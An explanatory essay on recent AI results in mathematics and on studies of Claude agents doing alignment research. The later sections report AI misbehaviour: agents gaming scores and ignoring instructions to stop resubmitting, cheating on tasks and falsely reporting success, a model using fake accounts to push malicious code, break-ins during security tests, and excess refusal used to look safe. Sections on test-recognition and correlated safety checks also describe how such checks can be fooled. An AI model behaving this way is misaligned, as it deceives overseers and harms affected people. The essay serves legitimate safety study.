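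The conjecture concerns a colouring puzzle. Each rule links two items, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. In some puzzles a solver can satisfy almost all the rules, and in others almost none. Khot conjectured that with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell the two kinds apart.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October as one of 372 results, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither the long code nor the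 short code used in earlier work. She called it a "crazy recursive construction" and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

The code, as Moshkovitz describes it, passes the earlier test for invention. But she had read the paper for only one evening, and found it so badly written that she needed AI help to follow it. A specialist who studies the code for longer may recognise its parts.

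The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, takes the opposite view of AI mathematics in general. He accepts that AI combines known ideas and thinks current language models probably can't come up with new ones, but he doesn't see this as a problem so far. He doesn't discuss the code, so Moshkovitz's more specific remark should count for more here. Gasarch also argues that even if AI fails to solve a problem for ten years, we can't conclude that known techniques are insufficient, because AI may still not have tried all the connections between them. This affects any estimate of how much invention a field needs.

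### A faster method for logic problems

In the 3-SAT problem, each condition lists three statements about true-or-false variables, at least one of which must hold. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Better methods could reduce c, but not to zero. Researchers assumed this to show that many other problems were hard.

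In October, OpenAI published a method that refutes the hypothesis. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the exponent is at most a constant times n × log log n/√(log n). The factor after n takes the place of c and shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 1/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶, and 1/16 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every possibility for any input that would fit in a computer's memory. So the discovery changes what theorists can assume, but won't help anyone solve a logic problem faster.

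Anthropic's model independently found a refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. People then worked with Claude on the presentation. At least three of the paper's 92 references are about octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems to have little to do with logic problems. These references suggest another combination of distant fields, though they can't establish where the idea came from.

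Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an "elementary and self-contained" 18-page proof, described by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves but call ChatGPT invaluable for exploring approaches and working out the details. People found this elementary proof within a month of learning that the hypothesis was false, so it may have gone unrefuted partly because few had expected it to be false. Most mathematicians had also expected the unit distance conjecture to hold. An AI system that puts equal effort into proving and disproving an accepted belief has an advantage in such cases, and alignment research also relies on beliefs that nobody has tested thoroughly.

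### How anyone knows the proofs are right

People can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand, but longer proofs depend on Lean. Lean confirms that each step follows, but Gasarch points out that someone may have translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean checks a different statement. A person still has to compare the two statements, which is far less work than checking a whole proof. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

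The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much work a checker can save. Anthropic released the proof in November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions it together with a later proof of another central conjecture, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof.

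A model that made only one error per million lines would average 17 errors in a text of that length, and its chance of making none would be e⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 24 million. Lean makes such a proof possible because it catches almost every error and identifies the faulty line, which the model can then repair. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a network can do with a nearly perfect checker, but it reveals little about how long a chain of reasoning the network could sustain alone.

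Published successes also don't show how often the models fail. OpenAI released 372 results, but that count doesn't include how many problems its models attempted or how many false proofs they produced. One clear success is enough to show that AI can find new results, but the failure rate matters a great deal when deciding how far to trust the next answer that no computer can check.

### METR's search for an acceleration

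A few spectacular discoveries need not mean that research as a whole has sped up. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, searched public records for signs of a speed-up. AI agents collected the figures, and METR checked whether the trends steepened around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not they were credited to AI.

The change was sharpest in computer security. Researchers reported nine vulnerabilities in cURL, a common data transfer tool, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from six in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Serious vulnerabilities increased less than minor ones.

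Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also looked at five established lists of open problems, such as David Hilbert's from 1900. AI had helped solve three of them in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considered this weak evidence, because people solve problems on most of these lists so rarely that a few extra solutions could be chance.

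METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. In one of them, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. AI had contributed five improvements, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Of METR's records, this one is closest to the alignment work of finding better training methods, so it is useful to weigh against the famous proofs.

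Part of METR's finding soon went out of date. One of its seven records was the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grows with n. Human researchers lowered it from 2.3737 to 2.3713 between 2010 and 2024. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's October results include a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which is a reduction about 50 times as large. In November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that longstanding problems were "dropping like flies" in all of mathematics. METR's figures end before most of these results.

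METR offers several possible reasons for the differences between fields. Companies may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, some problems may suit language models better, and AI laboratories may keep their improvements to training methods secret. If spending is the main reason, alignment research could accelerate once companies spend as much on it, but more spending would help less if the reason is that people can quickly confirm a vulnerability or a proof.

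### Answers without understanding

On 11 September 2026, before the largest of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) gives a practical reason to care about understanding. He argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask someone else for the right answers.

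The declaration shows why a solved problem is a weaker sign of progress than it used to be, though it doesn't weaken the evidence that AI can find new results. When people solved a famous problem, they normally had to understand it better first, so the solution was good evidence of understanding. With AI, a problem can be solved without anyone understanding it better. The day after OpenAI released its 372 results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

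This gap can close quickly, as it did for the Jacobian counterexample, and AI can help close it. According to Gasarch, Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. But Lean can't certify that an explanation is enlightening, so people have to judge that themselves. For an alignment method, they would need the explanation as well as the result to tell whether the method still applies when models change.

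### Questions that people had already posed

These discoveries show that networks can reach new results, even if every proof counts as a recombination. The sceptic's argument depended on networks failing outside their training data, but these networks solved problems that had no known answer to train on.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of research, because many fields lack the precise questions and reliable ways to check answers that were available in mathematics. Much of alignment research has no reliable way to check an answer. Aaronson wrote that everyone in his field who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position as his wife, Moshkovitz. She thought the future could be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out.

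A good question can contribute more than its answer. Khot's conjecture explained why progress on many separate problems had stopped at the same kind of limit, and it guided research for two decades before anyone proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis organised a large body of work even though it was false. Quanta Magazine reported in April that some AI systems had formulated conjectures and then proved them, but in all the cases discussed here, people supplied the conjecture. Alignment researchers who want to know whether a model is deceptive don't yet have a statement precise enough for an AI system to prove or refute. Formulating one would be closer to what Khot did than to what OpenAI's model did with his conjecture.

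## Trials of AI agents on alignment problems

Few questions in alignment research are as precise as Khot's conjecture, but solutions to some alignment problems can be scored numerically. In 2026, two teams from Anthropic and its fellowship programme let Claude agents work on such problems for days at a time and compared the agents' results with those of human researchers. The two studies are the most direct tests of whether AI can do alignment research, though they are not fully independent, because Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both.

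### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the first study, a small, weak model stands in for human supervisors. It labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger, stronger model trains on those labels. If the stronger model only copies the labels, it learns the mistakes. The problem of weak-to-strong supervision is to train the stronger model so that it uses its existing ability to judge the examples.

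Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters with a student of 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student accuracy of 64.6% gives a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one of 79.4% gives a PGR of 19.4/20 = 0.97. The PGR is 0 when the student accuracy equals the teacher's.

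Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent could train models, post findings to a shared forum, and submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and let it plan the rest. In earlier trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of an idea's main assumption.

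The comparison with people is uneven. The two researchers tuned existing methods without trying to devise new ones, and had far less working time than the agents. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and learn from each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting that test set.

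### One discovered method

The simplest of the published methods, which scored 0.68, is called MDL Curriculum. (MDL stands for "minimum description length", a theory that links learning to compression.) It works as follows:

1. The weak teacher gives each training example a probability, such as 90% that people preferred the first answer.
2. The method ranks the examples by how confident the teacher is and sets aside the more confident half.
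3. The strong model trains on that half for two passes.
4. The same model then trains on all the examples for three passes, with each step changing its weights half as much as before.

The teacher's confident labels are more likely to be right, so the student learns the reliable pattern first. The smaller steps then make the noisier labels less likely to overwrite what it has learned.

The methods that the human researchers tuned included training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones. MDL Curriculum uses these two methods in sequence, and it scored about three times as high as the best human-tuned method. In TasteVal's terms, it would count as Composed.

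Overlap Density, one of the less expected methods, scored 0.75. It keeps examples whose weak labels fit the way the strong model groups them, and it is likely to drop an example if most of the examples that the strong model represents similarly have the opposite label. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien". But it consists of standard statistical tools, and a specialist could probably rebuild it from a description of how they fit together, so it is better described as a surprising recombination than as an invention.

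### New data and a production model

To test whether the methods depended on the chat data, the researchers tried two of the best on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. Anthropic reports that the most effective method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

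Wen and colleagues also tried one method, EM Posterior, at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4. It estimates how often the teacher mislabels different kinds of example, then corrects the labels with the help of the strong model's own predictions. The result improved by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The strong model's predictions were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that they elicited them in too simple a way. Anthropic's summary calls EM Posterior the most effective method, but the technical report lists its PGR on the chat data as 0.78, well below the best.

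Transfer matters more for alignment than for most engineering because researchers want methods that will still work on future models. Encouragingly, one of the two methods transferred to both new kinds of data, but the production trial has provided no evidence yet that the agents' methods work on a frontier model.

A test on out-of-distribution data does not catch every false success, either. On the mathematics and code data, agents found patterns that let them predict the labels without using the teacher. The researchers had not foreseen this and disqualified those entries. Some of the patterns also held in the out-of-distribution data, so the test alone would not have exposed them.

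### Ten measured failures

In August 2026 a second team, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents on a wider set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table lists the failures and the held-out test for each.

| Failure | What the model does | Held-out test |
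|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | drops a correct answer to agree with the user | longer conversations built on false assumptions |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | a type of disguise absent from the other tests |
| Prompt injection | obeys an instruction hidden in its material | an agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | unseen text games |
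| Deception | says under pressure what it knows to be false | new situations that reward deceiving |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source does not support | checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | lets a person's group shape what it writes | scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information wrongly | cases under a different regulation |
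| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | science questions |

Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then searched for methods in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could not train the target on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, which prevented them from copying good behaviour into it.

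Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.4 of the gap on every benchmark gets an overall score of 0.4. One that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 gets only about 0.20, even though its ordinary average is higher, at about 0.60. A method gets zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark score, so agents had to improve all of them.

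According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also usually beat the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI invents new situations to provoke the failure.

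However, all ten reported methods scored lower than the untrained models on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues had rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a method could cause a ten-point drop and still pass. In the results of an earlier version, they wrote that the methods preserved capability. They now write that the methods "largely" preserve it, and they have dropped "Reliably" from the title.

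A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The agents' search therefore brought a real improvement up to about the middle of the ranking, but the audit detected no further improvement after that. Prompt injection, the only other failure they checked in this way, showed a similar pattern. Benchmarks may stop being a good guide once a method satisfies them, though small models may also have little room left to improve.

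### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea to write a detailed proposal, which the team then carried out faithfully. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents pulled ahead after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips, while the researchers earned $150.

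The researchers saw no results and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents learned from every attempt, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between them as direct. On three of the seven failures, any human idea that scored above zero also failed the check on general abilities. Someone able to run the method even once might have fixed this in an afternoon.

The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 scores, so it is partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above that method's true performance.

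Luck on that scale cannot explain all of the difference on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person achieved most of the same improvement on the first attempt, without running any experiments.

At their core, that person's idea and the agents' winning method both train the model to give its own honest answer under pressure, because a small model will often state a fact correctly and then contradict it when a user pushes back. The human idea concentrates on prompts where the model gives in. The agents' method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. For example, one prompt says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the other says that it is Canberra. The model learns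 to correct the first and accept the second, which keeps it from contradicting everything a user tells it. A researcher might also have added this clever refinement after seeing a first version go wrong.

### Larger models and a Claude checkpoint

Alignment training for a real product must address many failures at once. Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at the same time in a 32-billion-parameter model, and gave another twelve agents a week to do the same in a 72-billion-parameter model. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one, and improving one behaviour rarely made another significantly worse.

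The agents could have scored much higher by making the models refuse more requests. One version of the smaller model got an overall score of 48, compared with 21.6 for the winner, but it was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. This fault accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected versions. The researchers had added a check for it in advance because they knew that refusing is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

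In the most ambitious trial, a weaker model worked to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 was given an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model.

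This is an impressive result for so little data, but it doesn't mean that 60 hours of agent work can replace most of a company's alignment training. The agent worked to improve the model's score on the same audit used for the final evaluation, whereas Anthropic trained the released model for many purposes the audit does not cover. The checkpoint had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

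### Staying close to the literature

Most of the agents' methods followed published work. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents could change methods in response to results. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched about halfway through from training the model to imitate good answers to preference optimisation, which was working better but was also an established method.

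In the winning method for sycophancy, the agents combined and tuned two techniques already in the literature, activation steering and a form of self-distillation. Activation steering adjusts a network's internal activity while it writes, and here it pushes a copy of the model away from sycophantic patterns. The original model then trains to match the steered copy. Chen and colleagues measured what each part contributed by restricting what the agents could use. Agents that could only train models to imitate example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and allowing everything, including steering, raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

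The literature survey seemed to matter too. Without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than this. Agents with the survey and no internet also did better than agents with both, which is probably chance. If the survey does help, that supports Carlsmith's worry about scarce examples, because the problems that most need new methods usually have a smaller literature than sycophancy and jailbreaks do.

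To make the agents more original, Chen and colleagues also reran the search for sycophancy and power seeking, this time letting an agent train a method only if a language model rated it as sufficiently surprising. On a scale of 1 to 100, the winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 and 41, about the same as the agents' winning methods without the filter.

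On the benchmarks, the more novel methods did at least as well as the others. In the audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was less safe than the old one and barely safer than the untrained model. Sternlicht and colleagues found that AI judges are unreliable at assessing novelty. Since agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, they may partly have learned what the judge would accept. Still, the power-seeking result suggests that the agents' usual habits sometimes keep them from a better method they can find.

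Agents that worked on only one benchmark found even narrower methods. One team worked on a single test of prompt injection and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other tests of prompt injection, the winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and the average effect of their methods on other benchmarks was close to zero. A person who wants a general fix therefore has to supply several different measures of the failure, and a newly discovered failure may have none.

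### Whether directions help

The results of the two studies seem to conflict on whether people should tell agents where to start. In the weak-to-strong study, nine agents given different starting directions improved faster and reached higher final scores than nine agents given none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In the study of ten failures, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 that did not, and found no clear difference.

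Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague hint that left the method open, mainly so that the agents would try different approaches. Chen and colleagues gave all five agents in a team the same finished proposal and found no benefit. During development, Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents specific ideas written in advance by Claude, but these worked much worse than vague hints. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed, and agents wasted time on them.

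Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, but this didn't help either. They sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured variety as entropy, which could be at most 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, which is the entropy when 92% of the methods belong to one family and 8% to another.

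One possible explanation is that jailbreaks already had an approach that worked, so the agents lost little by all using it. In weak-to-strong supervision, the published methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so agents that settled early on a familiar approach were more likely to miss something better. If so, directions would help most on problems where the published methods are weakest. But the weak-to-strong study compared only one team of each kind, with an older model, and the difference between them could be partly due to chance.

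### Cheating and the limits of a score

Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their score without improving the method. Chen and colleagues found such attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from these cases. They detected the attempts with a model that read the agents' reasoning. This model may have missed some, and an agent that tried to hide what it was doing would be harder to catch.

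They chose measurable failures partly because tests set in advance can expose a bad method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks could go unnoticed even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

No outside team seems to have repeated either study. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the setup of the weak-to-strong study to examine how agents persuade one another, but it uses stored scores, so it does not test the original result. Other groups have instead tried agents on less well-defined questions.

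### Looser questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the researchers who wrote the original paper reviewed the result.

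The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The marks for originality were 3 and 2 out of 4, and no other mark on either paper was higher. The agents had proposed directions much like those in the original papers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the weak results as evidence against the ideas, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the experiments, the agents added caveats instead of designing better ones. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

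The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways, though newer models may do better. The failures pose problems for both sides of the debate. A lack of new ideas, which sceptics may blame, was one of the agents' lesser weaknesses. Optimists have to explain why the model that beat 28 researchers on benchmarks did so badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as good evidence.

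Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time, had more varied results. In one trial, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Researchers do this to create test cases for safety methods. The test was unintentionally easy, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. They then designed harder tests, worked to pass those, and produced a correct and useful method. Arcadia Impact considers this the most successful of its three published trials, and a second run of the task went similarly. The trial is the best evidence here that agents can sometimes choose a good measure without being told to.

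In another trial, agents had to collect evidence for an essay, and a language model graded their drafts. After about 150 submissions, the content had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the grades varied by chance and kept submitting in the hope of a higher one, even after the researchers told them to stop. Arcadia Impact adds that it had chosen the essay's conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to take the task less seriously as research.

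Repeated runs were very similar. In two runs of the essay task, different Claude models each decided, without being prompted, to calculate how much of a popular testing program Claude had written, and used the result as their main evidence. Many agents working in parallel may therefore produce fewer independent ideas than expected from their number. A conclusion shared by several agents is also weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached by several people with different training.

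People still seem to matter in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied how people direct research agents that create benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with the ideas. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results. Their agents did not need a person's idea to raise a score, but people had chosen the benchmarks, inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each by hand, and discarded the benchmarks that did not measure the failure properly.

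## From work that can be checked to work that cannot

Chen and colleagues' agents could work towards a score because people had already decided which benchmarks measured each failure. Someone also has to decide what a better score means for the safety of a model the public will use, and no benchmark can settle that. The sceptic's last step, that nobody should trust AI with novel alignment research, is most plausible for this kind of judgement, because a bad answer can look just like a good one.

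### A convincing but wrong assessment

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) imagine a chain of AI generations in which each one helps people do alignment research on the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model and uses it to help with alignment research on its successor.

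Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, because it depends on tasks that are hard to supervise. They say this could happen even if agents don't sabotage the research and someone finds a way to align the next model.

One such task is deciding what a proxy measures. Developers can't put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply.

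An incident at AISI shows how hard alignment can be to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a security exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and the test results are consistent with both.

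Another hard task is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find that the next model is probably not scheming. If all ten rely on the same false theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong, even if the researchers did each experiment carefully.

Even work that looks easy to check requires judgements like these. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test situations, and how to interpret what the model does.

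Scientists have made many errors of judgement, and later work has usually corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment it might come too late, since developers might not discover an error until after they had deployed a misaligned model.

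### Why AI errors may be harder to find

People would also make mistakes in such assessments. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot.

The most important factor is optimisation pressure. When developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose the research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80, and training removes 72 of those 80. Reviewers would catch only eight of the 28 errors that remain. The research is much better, but reviewers who find so few errors may trust it too much. Further training could also teach agents to make their remaining errors look more convincing.

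Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. Reviewers could easily check for this once they knew about it, but less obvious clues could reveal a test in the same way.

Agents built on the same model are also likely to share blind spots, because they share weights and training data. As a small example, different Claude models settled on the same main evidence in Arcadia Impact's repeated runs. Agents produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another.

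Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might rest on an argument that no human can follow. This is the most speculative reason, and it applies less to the near future, when the aim is research at the level of top human experts.

Some errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. A programmer can discover both by checking the code. The worry is that models will keep behaving this way in work that nobody can check as well.

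A recent mistake by Anthropic's agents was harder to notice. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had used agents to search for relevant transcripts and had scanned about 141,000. The agents missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

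Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but all four occurred in tests that one outside partner had built and misconfigured. Finding them again is therefore only limited evidence that the search would find an incident with a different cause.

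### Five tests with a shared weakness

Running several tests helps much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose a developer runs five tests for a dangerous flaw, and each test misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

Suppose instead that in one flawed model out of ten, a shared cause makes all five tests miss the flaw. For example, the model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well. Each test still has an overall miss rate of 20% if it independently misses the flaw in one-ninth of the other models, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the chance that all five miss is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, or about 0.1, which is more than 300 times as high as it would be if all the misses were independent.

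The table shows how this affects a safety assessment, assuming that one model in ten has the flaw and that models without it always pass.

| Tests passed | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | Chance of a flaw with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 226 | 1 in 82 |
| 5 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 91 |
| 10 | 1 in 88 million | 1 in 91 |

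With the shared cause, a developer gains almost nothing from the third test onwards. A different kind of test would help far more. If it also had a miss rate of 20% but did not share the cause, a model that passed all six tests would have about a 1 in 450 chance of being flawed. An agent that can produce a hundred similar experiments overnight may therefore add less to a safety assessment than one researcher with a different method.

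The individual miss rates are the same in both columns, so a developer can't use them to work out which column applies. To find out, she could plant the flaw in 30 models and count how often all the tests miss it. She would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure due to the shared cause (1 − 0.9³⁰). But this works only if planted flaws behave like natural ones. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training may be better at recognising tests than one that researchers trained briefly to be deceptive.

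Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a map helps only with the dependencies somebody has thought of. Developers could instead ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's selection.

### Whether one research skill brings its relatives

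If reviewers' approval is an unreliable guide, developers need another way to train agents for these tasks. One option is to train them on related tasks that are easy to check and rely on generalisation to the tasks that are not. For example, if developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since anyone can check a prediction. But the training is only as good as those tests. If they measure politeness more than honesty, the agent may mostly learn to predict politeness.

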